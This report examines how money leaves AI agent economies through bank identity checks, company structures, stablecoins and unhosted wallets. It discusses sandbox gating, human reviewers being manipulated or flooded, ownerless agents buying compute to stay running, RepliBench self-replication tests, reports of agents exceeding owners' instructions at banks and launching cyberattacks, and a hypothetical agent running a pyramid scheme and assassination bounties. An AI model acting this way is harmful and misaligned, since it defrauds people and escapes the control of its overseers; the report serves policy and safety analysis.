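# Identity checks, stablecoins and payment protocols as ways for money to leave AI agent economies

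## Agent economies and the points where money can leave them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, calling other programs, writing and running code, and placing orders. Some of these actions cost or earn money. An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, for instance by buying data, computing time or finished work.

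An exit point is a place where value held by an AI agent becomes bank money, goods, services or human labour outside the agent economy. Some exits have had checks for decades. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and an AI agent cannot pass that check in its own name, but a crypto wallet requires no such check. Whether anything separates agent markets from the human economy therefore depends on which exit the money takes, who operates it, and whether they can refuse the transaction.

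### The sandbox economy

The vocabulary comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind. The paper calls an agent economy a "sandbox economy", after the closed environments in which programmers run code they do not trust. The name fits best where designers intend to keep the agent economy separate from the human one.

Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent economy by its origin and its permeability. It is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as safe experiments, and emergent if it grows up unplanned as many people and firms put agents to work. Permeability is how far events inside the agent economy can affect the human economy, and the reverse. The two vary independently. A government could set up a market for agents on purpose and still leave it permeable, and early proposals for AI sandboxes were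 of this kind. An emergent and fully permeable economy is hardly a sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues concede that it would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy, and they expect something close to that unless somebody changes course.

One worry about a porous agent economy, meaning one that money can leave, is contagion. Researchers commonly blame automated trading programs for the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse, and today's agents are far more capable than those programs. In a porous economy, the losses from a similar crash could fall on people who never used an agent. Agents that learned to exploit each other would also be defrauding people, whereas in a sealed market the same behaviour would harm nobody outside it.

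Sealing the economy off would remove the danger, but it would also defeat the economy's purpose. The paper argues that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents must also deal with people and ordinary businesses, who trade in ordinary currencies. In one of its scenarios, two people's AI assistants are trying to book the same accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in return for a payment in virtual currency, which it can spend on a later request that matters more to its user. That payment can stay among agents permanently, but the payment for the room has to leave the agent economy because the hotel has staff and suppliers to pay.

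The paper calls permeability a "critical and controllable design variable" but also says that no single actor controls it. Both can be true only if "controllable" means controllable by many parties acting jointly. An exchange that turns agents away loses their fees and achieves little if a competitor accepts them. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, which is one reason they think a permeable economy is the default.

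They also say that some impermeability may emerge by itself, for example from practical difficulties in transactions between people and AIs. Identity checks at banks seem to be one such difficulty. Because these checks were not designed to contain software, nobody is responsible for noticing when they stop doing so.

A separate currency for agents would be a more deliberate barrier. Agents would settle their fast, frequent trades in it, and problems in that currency would spread less easily to the dollar or the euro. People could still exchange one for the other, for example to give an agent a budget for computing or for acting in the real world. Tomašev and colleagues want that exchange to be regulated, perhaps with some human oversight. They would take similar care with other points where money can pass between the two economies. For schemes that pay people, such as a basic income in a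 community currency, they suggest asking for proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique human.

The plan's weakness is that a special currency insulates the agent economy only if agents use it. An agent that can already get a token worth a dollar has little reason to prefer one whose exchange for other money is supervised.

### Gates and the people who watch them

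*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a second paper from much the same group, examines in more detail what a barrier would need. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, first appears as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. In that case, safety would depend partly on the market that connects them.

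Under the proposal, the agent market would run in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real-world financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing freely, and a person would verify their outputs, including financial transactions, before those outputs affect anything real. Full insulation would be safest but would make the market unrealistic, so the sandbox would be permeable, with operators defining, monitoring and gating every channel in or out. Circuit breakers would slow or halt activity when risk indicators rise sharply. Before entering, every agent, including those that other agents help create, would need a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity.

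Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the "leakage problem". The market has value because it can affect the world, but every channel through which it does so could also let dangerous capabilities out. They also have limited trust in the human check, because a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they can read. A reviewer who spends one minute on each payment can clear only 480 in an eight-hour day, while the earlier paper *Virtual Agent Economies* considers AI systems that make thousands of decisions in an instant. That paper therefore assigns the first checks to automated monitors and the hardest cases to people, which makes the human workload manageable but leaves most of the checking to other software.

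Both papers propose designs but report no trials, and both recommend small, well-defined pilots before anyone builds at scale. The closest evidence on how well gates work when people can profit by getting around them comes from financial firms' and governments' experience with crypto.

### Accounts, tokens and wallets

A bank account is a bank's record of what it owes a named customer, and bank money is the balance on that record. Know your customer (KYC) is a financial firm's legal duty to establish who a customer is before serving them. It is part of the anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require firms to monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and screen customers against sanctions lists.

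A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together by agreeing on which transactions have taken place, so no single company has to run it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies meet, identifies several features of cryptocurrencies that bear on AI, including that payments are irreversible and that anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification.

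A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Most issuers try to hold the price by keeping dollars or government bonds in reserve. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body whose recommendations serve as the global anti-money-laundering (AML) standard. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) puts the total market value of stablecoins at $316 billion in October 2025. Tokens backed by dollar assets made up more than nine-tenths of that value. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) describes stablecoins as a plausible medium for software that has to pay often, automatically and in near real time. The same paper says that duties such as sanctions screening still apply when payments take this new route.

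A wallet holds the cryptographic keys that move tokens, so whoever has the keys controls the tokens. In an unhosted wallet, only the user holds the keys. In a custodial wallet, a firm holds them for an identified customer. That firm is a crypto service provider, a business that exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto for others. FATF calls such businesses virtual asset service providers (VASPs). They are subject to AML rules, including the Travel Rule, which requires them to pass on the sender's and recipient's identity with a transfer. FATF's standards place these duties mostly on intermediaries, so a transfer between two unhosted wallets may involve nobody who is required to identify the sender or recipient.

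An off-ramp is a service that turns crypto into bank money or cash, and an on-ramp does the reverse. A stablecoin's issuer typically buys it back only from its direct customers, mostly crypto service providers and institutions that have been through its checks, so other holders have to find another buyer.

This does not mean that agents already make large volumes of payments this way. Allen and colleagues see promise in payment systems that avoid the "human-ownership model" of traditional finance, but they find that crypto is not widely used for payments. They ask its supporters to demonstrate its benefits for agents with numbers.

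### From earning to cashing out

Suppose an agent checks other people's software for bugs at two dollars a job. It gets paid when a customer, perhaps another agent, sends two dollars in stablecoins to its address. A marketplace or the customer might demand to know who runs the agent, but the payment itself doesn't require that information.

The agent then holds the money in either a custodial or an unhosted wallet. In a custodial wallet, the balance belongs to a customer whose name is known to the firm that runs the wallet, and the firm can close the account. An unhosted wallet has no account for a firm to close, and its keys may be stored in a file on the server where the agent runs.

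Next, the agent moves the money to its owner, to a second agent that it pays for help, or through a series of new addresses. If a custodial firm holds the money, it can refuse to send it. For transfers between unhosted wallets, the stablecoin's issuer is usually the only other party that might intervene. It can often freeze an address, which prevents that address from moving the issuer's tokens.

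Finally, the agent spends the money or cashes out. If it buys a data file from another agent, the two dollars stay inside the agent economy. The money leaves when an exchange pays dollars into somebody's bank account, a shop ships a parcel, a cloud company rents out a machine, or a person accepts the tokens as wages for a job. Discussions of crypto controls tend to focus on the first of these, the off-ramp, because that is where the regulated firms are. But FATF reports cases in which criminals and sanctioned groups bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and never cashed out through an intermediary. For example, North Korean entities used the stablecoin USDT in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper for munitions. Limited data make it hard to tell how common ordinary purchases with stablecoins have become.

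### Who stands behind the agent

A payment on a blockchain looks much the same whoever ordered it, so it is easy to confuse situations that call for quite different responses.

In the simplest case, such as an assistant booking a hotel room, an agent spends money for a known principal, the person or company it acts for and who is legally responsible for it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states the rule most proposals assume, that the principal keeps legal accountability while limits on the agent's authority, monitoring and means of recourse constrain what the agent does. The service exists to make payments outside the agent economy, so blocking them would protect nobody. The agent is safe if it buys what its principal wanted, within the sum allowed. The danger is error or trickery, such as the "agent traps" that *Virtual Agent Economies* warns of, which are web pages or inputs built to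 lure an agent into unauthorised spending. An identity check on the payer does little against a trap, because the principal would pass the check and the stolen money would leave in the principal's name.

People may instead use agents to hide their own money. They are legally responsible and do not want to be found, and they use agents as other launderers have used hired couriers and borrowed bank accounts. North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025 and spread the proceeds over more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, probably to complicate tracing, according to FATF. Exits matter here because they are where the holder of an anonymous balance has to deal with someone who can ask for a name. An exit protects society when that person does ask and the answer is true. The AML record applies almost directly to this situation, and the main open question is how much cheaper software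 makes hiding money.

An agent with no accountable principal is harder to classify. Its owner may have died or lost control of it, or it may never have had an owner that a court could recognize. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of joining AI to cryptocurrency, though they leave open which of these threats are realistic. A wallet alone does not make an agent unstoppable, since somebody can still switch off the machines it runs on, but the agent can use the wallet to pay for more machines. Money that leaves the agent economy can buy such an agent computing time and human labor. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers a collective of agents that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. Refusing to process its payments would then be a form of containment, which is much more than a bank's identity checks are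 expected to provide.

KYC fits this last situation badly. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, notes that the rules assume a human account holder and raises the question of who the "customer" is when an agent controls a wallet and transacts independently. An exchange that sees only an address cannot tell an ownerless agent from a launderer's agent. It can ask who the owner is, but a hired front man could claim to own either. One situation can also turn into another. An attacker who takes over the hotel-booking assistant could use it to move money under someone else's name, and an agent whose owner stops monitoring it may keep trading until its balance runs out.

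## Why an AI agent cannot open a bank account, and who can open one for it

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (31 CFR 1020.220) requires a US bank to collect a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. Nearly all of these are hard for an AI agent to provide.

| What the bank needs | An individual | A company | An AI agent |
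|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Legal name | Registered name | A label chosen by its operator |
| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | Usually a home or business street address | Principal place of business, local office or other physical location | At most, the site of a rented server |
| Identification number | Taxpayer number, or for foreigners a passport or similar number | Taxpayer number, or for some foreign firms other government papers | None |
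| Typical documents | Driver's license or passport | Articles of incorporation, business license or partnership agreement | None |

The bank then must verify the customer's identity "within a reasonable time after the account is opened", so a customer may be able to use an account before the bank has finished checking. The bank can examine documents or use other methods, such as comparing the customer's answers with a credit bureau's records or asking other banks for references. It must also check whether the customer is on government lists of known or suspected terrorists.

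The bank needs to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer really is. If it can't, its written procedures should cover when to refuse the account, what the customer may do with the account while the bank is still checking, when to close it, and when to report the matter to the authorities.

An AI agent could handle much of the paperwork for a bank account, such as filling in forms, answering emails and uploading files, but it has no official identity to put on them. Banks can open accounts for companies, which also have no date of birth or face, because governments register companies and issue documents to prove it.

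### Legal personhood

That registration makes the company a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The banking rules depend on this status because they define a customer as "a person that opens a new account", as reproduced in FindLaw's *Definitions*. eCFR's *General Provisions* defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, several other bodies and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

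US law does not treat an AI agent as any of these. But the last phrase is open-ended, so if a legislature made some kind of software a legal person, the banking definition would seem to cover it without amendment. The software could then presumably get a number and a certificate as companies do. The obstacle is the agent's legal status, which better models will not change.

When an individual opens an account for a minor, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the rules treat that individual as the customer, rather than the minor or the group. By the same reasoning, anyone who opened an account for an AI agent would be the customer, whatever name they gave the account.

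Other countries have similar rules because they follow the same international standard. Under FATF's Recommendation 10, financial firms should identify customers and verify their identity from reliable, independent sources, identify the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the relationship and keep monitoring it. A firm that cannot complete the identity checks should not open the account. FATF defines a beneficial owner as a natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, so the firm should trace ownership and control through any intermediate companies to a human being.

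### The people behind a company

US banks did not always have to know who owned or controlled their company customers. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes these rules, described this gap in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). It allowed criminals and corrupt officials to use the financial system anonymously.

The rule that closed this gap now appears as eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*. A bank must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If five people each own a fifth of a company, none of them reaches the threshold, so the bank doesn't have to identify any owners. But the company must still name someone who controls it, and FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* specify that this must be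 a high-level official responsible for how the organization is run.

The bank has to verify the identities of the people the company names, but it doesn't have to investigate whether they are the people the company should have named. It may rely on what the company's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. FinCEN says companies may not name nominees or "straw men", but it leaves the company responsible for following that rule, so a dishonest company may name a real person who controls nothing.

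In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time an existing company customer opens another account. Banks must still run the check for the first account, when they have reason to doubt earlier answers, and when their own risk procedures require it.

A separate law, the Corporate Transparency Act, was supposed to give the federal government a record of company owners. In August 2026 the Treasury announced a final rule that permanently exempts US companies and US persons from reporting (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury will also delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The rule took effect on August 14, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI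 Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

A bank must still ask a US company who owns it, but if the company gives a false answer, FinCEN will have no ownership report from the company to check that answer against.

Once the account is open, an eCFR provision on banks' anti-money-laundering programs requires the bank to monitor it for suspicious transactions and update customer information when the risk calls for it. Payments by an agent and by the account's owner both come from the same customer, so the bank may have no reason to ask who made a payment unless the pattern looks unusual. FinCEN sets no fixed schedule for rechecking ownership.

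### Armstrong's argument for crypto

On March 9, 2026, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, argued on X that these obstacles would push agents toward crypto. He wrote that agents would soon make more transactions than humans, and that they "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet" (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *When AI agents start making payments*).

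According to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026), Armstrong argues that many services require payment details tied to a verified person's account, and an agent that cannot pay gets stuck partway through its task. He says a crypto wallet would remove that obstacle. In another post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots*, he wrote that agents "can't wait three days for a wire".

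Armstrong has a commercial interest in this being true, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to reject it. Coinbase had launched Agentic Wallets less than a month earlier, and it also runs Base, the blockchain network on which those wallets trade.

An AI agent cannot be a bank's customer. Because it isn't a legal person, it cannot legally own a wallet either, but it can hold the wallet's keys, which is usually enough to move money.

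Most agents can use a bank account that is not in their own name, so being unable to open one does not mean they will use crypto. An assistant that books hotels can spend from its user's account or card. Even Coinbase's product has a user, who sets the agent's spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*. That user can probably open a bank account too. The choice between a bank account and a wallet then depends on speed, cost and convenience rather than identity rules, and crypto may well be better for tiny, frequent payments.

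Armstrong's argument does hold for an agent with no principal, or one whose principal does not want the bank to know about them. FinTech Weekly reports that x402, the payment protocol that Coinbase's wallets use, had handled more than 50 million transactions by the time of his post. That figure counts payments, so it cannot show how many of the paying agents lacked a person who could have used a bank.

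According to a second article in FinTech Weekly (2026), he does not address what happens when things go wrong at scale. A bank cannot prevent an agent from making errors or being tricked, but it knows the customer and can block the account.

### A company with nobody in it

To give an agent a business account, a person usually owns a company and lets the agent do the company's work. The company is the bank's customer, the person appears on the ownership form, and the agent operates the account with the person's permission. The identification rules do not forbid this.

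In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how the person might then be able to leave. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a common and flexible kind of US company. They adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires it to act as a particular program decides. Then the only member, or owner, withdraws. If the company continues to exist without a member, the program effectively controls a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, although no legislature has granted the program any rights.

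Under a uniform act that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, so Bayern's argument works only if the operating agreement can override that default. Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of company law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control companies but found the prospect alarming, because he expected such companies to do best in crime and other antisocial activities. They could also move to a more permissive jurisdiction if one government tried to stop them.

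Even if Bayern's opponents are wrong, a company run entirely by software would have trouble opening a bank account. A company without members has nobody who owns 25 percent, which the banking rule allows, but it must still name an individual who runs it. If only software runs the company, it would have to lie or appoint a human manager.

The human manager is a harder case if the operating agreement obliges him to carry out whatever the program decides. The bank can verify his passport, and his title is on the company's paperwork, but he is not responsible for how the organization is run in the sense FinCEN seems to intend. A bank that relies on the form would probably not notice, because the form has no question about whether the manager has to follow a program's decisions.

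LoPucki also argued that governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. A later federal requirement to report company ownership might have partly answered that objection, but US companies are now exempt.

### The accounts that agents are said to open alone

In 2026 several outlets reported that agents could now pass the identity check. AI Productivity's *AI Agents Can Now Open Business Bank Accounts Without Human Help* claimed that agents could complete the whole process, including KYC, "without a human touching the keyboard". The article names no provider, but its description resembles a service from Meow, a US financial technology company. Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* repeated Meow's statement that an agent could apply for an account and complete the identity checks from a single prompt.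 Meow's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), advertised "full onboarding, KYC included".

*Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*, by Meow's chief executive (Arvanaghi, 2026), describes in more detail how the agent applies for an account and a human verifies their identity. The agent signs up with an email address and retrieves the passcode from the user's inbox. It asks for the company's name, industry and ownership details, submits them, and sends an identity-verification link to the company's human beneficial owner. The owner gives Plaid, an outside verification service, a social security number, a photo of a driver's license and a selfie. Plaid tells Meow whether the owner has passed, and the agent learns only the result.

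So the verified person is the beneficial owner, and the agent does the clerical work around the check. This matches a test by the venture fund Archetype, described in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). The tester typed one prompt and did nothing more until a human had to sign off on the verification documents.

Meow's *How do I open a bank account using an AI agent* (2026) makes the more modest claim that nobody has to click through a dashboard, which seems accurate.

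Once the account is open, the agent can by default read balances and prepare payments, but a person has to approve each payment. Customers can instead choose what Meow calls full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without asking, within limits such as a maximum per transaction and a list of approved recipients. Each agent gets its own access key, which the customer can delete immediately. These controls could be useful, but Meow and its customers choose them, and the customer identification rule does not require them.

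Arvanaghi sharply distinguishes Meow from competitors such as Mercury and Brex, where a person has to set up the account before an agent can use it. The difference can matter to a founder who wants to save time, but it has little effect on who answers to the bank, because either way the bank's records point to a company and a human behind it. AI Productivity's article raises the question of who is legally responsible when an agent opens an account. Responsibility starts with the company, because it is the customer, but its owner does not automatically have to pay its debts. The identity check therefore gives investigators somebody to question without guaranteeing that anybody will repay the loss.

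### False and borrowed identities

Everything so far assumes that the person named on the form is real and has agreed to be named. Fraud can make both assumptions false, and did so long before AI agents. Axios' *How scammers use Arizona's lax LLC laws to steal money* (2024) described criminals who set up companies in their victims' names and used them to open business accounts. An 84-year-old woman in Tucson found that more than $10,000 had gone from her account to a company she had never heard of, which listed her as its only member. Her bank refunded the money. The apparently genuine owner in the bank's records was the victim herself.

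Generative AI adds to this problem because it can produce convincing images, video and documents. FinCEN warned banks about this in November 2024, saying they had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, including false identity documents that criminals used to get past verification. The increase is a warning sign, but it can't be used to calculate how often forgeries succeed, because the reports leave out those that nobody notices.

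These reports mostly concern people who use AI as a tool. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether an agent could get through an identity check by itself in *RepliBench* (April 2025), a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. The models struggled with identity checks, among other things. Those models are now several generations old, so the result should not reassure anyone about current ones. But it suggests that in early 2025 the checks were harder for models than many of the technical steps, such as renting computers from a cloud company.

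An agent without an owner might not need to forge an identity document if it could pay someone to open an account in their own name. The bank would verify a genuine document and still not learn who controlled the money. But the hired person would be traceable, and could back out, go to the police or keep the money.

### Borrowed logins and the Arizona investigation

The easiest way to put an agent in charge of an account is to give it the password. The bank has already verified the customer, and the agent logs in as that customer. Reuters reported in October 2026 that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup had begun to restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to the news site Arab 48's *أريزونا تحقّق جنائيًا* (2026). Some banks had detected agents trying to log in with details that the account holders had provided.

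The banks could not easily tell whether an agent was following the customer's instructions or acting without clear approval, so several strengthened their monitoring and blocked some of what outside agents do. These measures protect customers from agents that exceed their instructions, but they also stop agents that are following them. This may push some users toward services like Meow, or toward crypto for reasons closer to Armstrong's than those the identity rules provide.

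On November 18, 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office was conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to a Reuters report that NDTV republished as *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. Mayes said her office was looking at whether someone was violating state law on an ongoing basis. It had contacted banks in Arizona, but she would not name them or describe their replies, and she did not name the other AI companies.

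Arizona is investigating, but nobody has been charged, and the public reports do not establish that an agent broke into any bank, whose agent it was, or whether money moved. "Infiltration" could mean an attack on a bank's systems, or it could mean that an agent logged in with a password the account's owner had given it and then did something the owner had not asked for. The reports of borrowed logins make the second reading plausible, but they do not show that Arizona is investigating a case of that kind.

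Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. The lawsuit, which is not evidence about Arizona's banks, followed reports that OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on their own, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

When an AI agent uses a customer's login, the bank's original identity check still shows who is responsible for the account. The bank may have that person's name, address, taxpayer number and a copy of their passport, but these don't show who or what sent a particular payment. To find that out, the bank has to rely on login security and monitoring, or on newer credentials that tie an agent to the person or organization it acts for.

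## Holding and moving stablecoins without an account

Creating an unhosted wallet takes only a calculation, so nobody has to accept the holder as a customer first, as a bank does before it opens an account.

On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for stablecoins, wallet software picks a random number up to 78 digits long, called the private key. From it the software computes a public key, and from the public key a shorter string called the address, which works like an account number. These calculations are practically impossible to reverse, so the holder can publish the address without revealing the private key. The whole process takes a fraction of a second and doesn't need an internet connection. The holder doesn't have to apply for an address, because no institution issues them.

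An agent that can write and run code should find it easy to hold and move stablecoins without an account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, note that agents could in principle use public software libraries to build their own blockchain tools, even if their developers never gave them a wallet. An agent can also easily create a thousand addresses. FATF warns that criminals often create new addresses and abandon old ones, which makes it harder for investigators to link transfers to a suspect.

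Anyone who copies the key can spend the money, and if the holder loses it, no helpdesk can issue another.

### Following a 100-dollar transfer

Suppose an agent that writes market reports owes $100 to an agent that supplied it with data. Both use unhosted wallets and settle in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle.

A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, records the token balance of each address. The wallets themselves don't hold the tokens. USDC's contract records balances in millionths of a dollar, so a $100 payment subtracts 100,000,000 units from the sender's balance and adds them to the recipient's.

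The paying agent's software writes an instruction containing the recipient's address and the amount, then signs it with the private key. The signature proves that the sender had the key, without revealing the key or the sender's name. The software sends the signed instruction to a computer on the Ethereum network, which forwards it to others. Validators, the computers that add batches of transactions to the blockchain, check the signature and run the contract. If the balance is large enough and the issuer has not barred either address, the contract updates the table.

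The sender normally also pays a network fee, which Ethereum charges in its own currency, ether. An agent with a thousand dollars in USDC and no ether therefore can't move the USDC until somebody sends it some ether or pays the fee on its behalf. This is a small obstacle, but the source of a new wallet's first ether can be a useful clue for tracing the wallet.

The transfer usually shows up within seconds. After about 15 minutes the payment is final, because validators could not reverse it without losing a great deal of their own money. The recipient can send the money back, but the sender cannot force them to.

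The table below follows the money from the payer's owner to the payee's owner.

| Step | Who handles it | Whom they identify |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's owner buys 100 dollars of USDC | An exchange | The owner, as its customer |
| The USDC goes to the paying agent's wallet | The same exchange | The owner, and whoever the owner names as recipient |
| The agent signs the payment | The agent's software | Nobody |
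| The instruction reaches the network | The operator of a network computer | Nobody by name, though the operator may log an internet address |
| The contract updates its table | Validators | Nobody |
| The payee's owner sells the USDC for dollars | An exchange | The owner, as its customer |

The only named people are those who buy stablecoins from an exchange at the beginning or sell them to one at the end, and the agents may not need either step. The paying agent may have earned its 100 dollars in stablecoins from other agents, so its owner didn't have to buy them from an exchange. The payee may then spend them on another agent's work instead of selling them.

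FATF guidance tells crypto service providers to collect information on both the sender and the recipient, even when a customer's money goes to or from an unhosted wallet. But an exchange has only a limited view of what happens to the money several wallets later.

### Why nobody has to check the transfer

A stablecoin's primary market consists of the issuer and the direct customers it has checked. Some issuers also accept members of the public as direct customers. Everyone else gets tokens from other holders in the secondary market. FATF finds that most illicit stablecoin activity takes place there.

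Both agents in the example are in the secondary market. Circle can see their transfer because the blockchain is public, and it can freeze an address. But it has never dealt with either agent or its owner, so it sees only the two addresses and the amount, not who controls the addresses.

FATF's standards place anti-money-laundering duties mainly on crypto service providers. An issuer that sells or redeems its tokens also has these duties, but issuing a token does not by itself create them. Making wallet software or devices does not create them either, unless the company also handles its users' transactions. People who move their own tokens generally have no such duties, apart from obeying sanctions.

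FATF describes transfers between two unhosted wallets as "not explicitly subject" to anti-money-laundering controls. The same is broadly true of cash, which people can hand to each other without an identity check. But cash is bulky and the two people have to meet, while someone can send a stablecoin across the world in seconds.

As a result, nobody is obliged to report a suspicious transfer made without an account, and nobody knows how many transfers are made this way. FATF once tried to measure them, but the figures from different companies varied too much for it to publish a definitive estimate.

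The gap existed before AI agents, and it applies whether or not the holder is human. Agents add the question of whether the companies that provide them count as crypto service providers. A company that hosts agents for thousands of customers and keeps the keys to their wallets probably does, because it is safeguarding other people's crypto. A company that sells the same agent as software that customers run with their own keys probably doesn't, though the two products might look almost identical to the customer.

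FATF faces a similar problem with decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending services that run on smart contracts. It looks for a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service, and says many such services are decentralised in name only. If regulators cannot find such a person, there may be nobody to regulate. Regulators could apply the same test to agents, and it would cover most of them because most have an operator.

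### Who holds an agent's keys

In a custodial wallet, a firm holds the key instead of the agent. The agent sends the firm a request, and the firm signs the transfer if the request is within the customer's rules, such as a daily limit or a list of approved recipients. If the paying and receiving agents use the same firm, it may change the two balances in its own records without using the blockchain. This avoids the network fee, and the firm has both customers' details.

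Spending limits don't require a custodian. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need a second signature, from a person or a more trusted agent, before money can move. A smart contract can enforce this rule even if somebody has tricked the agent, whereas an instruction not to spend more than 100 dollars works only if the agent follows it.

At the other extreme, the agent's software has the key and can sign any transaction. Marino and Juels describe several products that help developers build agents that manage wallets, including Coinbase's AgentKit, which Coinbase promoted by saying that "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". Using such a toolkit doesn't determine who controls the wallet. If the key is stored in a file on a server, whoever runs the server, such as the agent's owner, can normally copy the key and empty the wallet.

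To give an agent sole control, a developer needs a way to remove their own access. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A program can create a key inside it and never let the key out. ElizaOS, which makes a framework for building crypto agents, has partnered with the blockchain network Oasis so that developers can run agents on a network of machines with these environments.

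This is the closest thing to an agent that owns its wallet, but it still depends on people. Somebody writes the program and may keep the power to update it. If the agent relies on a large language model that a company runs elsewhere, that company can cut it off. The money would then be stuck in the wallet, possibly forever.

### Marino and Juels' argument

Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech argue from four properties of blockchains that access to crypto and smart contracts creates "categorically new vectors of AI harm".

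- **Sovereignty:** No bank or government stands between the two sides of a transaction, so in general nobody can halt it or freeze an account.
- **Immutability:** Nobody can reverse a completed transaction, and in most cases nobody can change or delete a smart contract, including its creator.
- **Pseudonymity:** The blockchain shows addresses and amounts but not names.
- **Trustless transactions:** A smart contract can hold a payment and release it automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can trade without trusting each other or relying on a court.

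From these they derive three routes to harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Autonomy follows from sovereignty and immutability. An agent that learns to avoid the controls at exchanges could use crypto to cause harm. It would be very hard to stop, and the damage would be hard to undo. Some of the harm would be direct, like fraud or bribery. Marino and Juels also worry about activity that looks innocent, such as ordinary crypto trading, because a dangerous agent could use the profits to buy computing power for a cyberattack.

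Because pseudonymity keeps agents anonymous, investigators might be unable to trace a harmful transaction to the agent behind it, and so unable to shut the agent down. They might not even realize an agent was involved, which would make it hard to estimate how common the problem is.

Transactions that don't require the parties to trust each other can be carried out automatically. Criminals have good reason to distrust one another, so a contract that guarantees payment would make it easier for an agent to hire them. It could also attract honest suppliers, such as a seller of computing power who doesn't know who the buyer is.

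Their running example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can take the contract down, so it continues to attract victims even if the agent stops running. The contract is also hard to trace to the agent, which is free to launch more. Finally, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and offers an automatically paid bounty for killing them.

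Marino and Juels conclude that developers should treat the mere ability to access crypto as a dangerous capability, since an agent that can get crypto can get most other things. They want developers to test for this ability before releasing any agent, including agents that are not supposed to have a wallet.

They also grant several objections. The four properties have gaps: exchanges can identify people, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and a public ledger helps investigators as well as criminals. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, and some smart contracts contain an "escape hatch" that lets somebody change them. Fears about AI error, misuse and misalignment may be overblown. And the harms may be familiar crypto crimes, only committed by AI agents. They reply to this last objection that agents have traits of their own, such as their ability to scale and their tendency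 to err or pursue goals that nobody gave them.

The objection about gaps most weakens the claim of sovereignty, at least for stablecoins, because an issuer that can freeze a token still has some control over it. An agent could switch to ether, which has no issuer, but its savings could then fall sharply in value.

The claim of immutability is stronger. The Ethereum community will not rewrite the blockchain's history because an agent sent a few thousand dollars to the wrong address. An agent with access to a bank account can also make a bad payment, but a bank can often get the money back.

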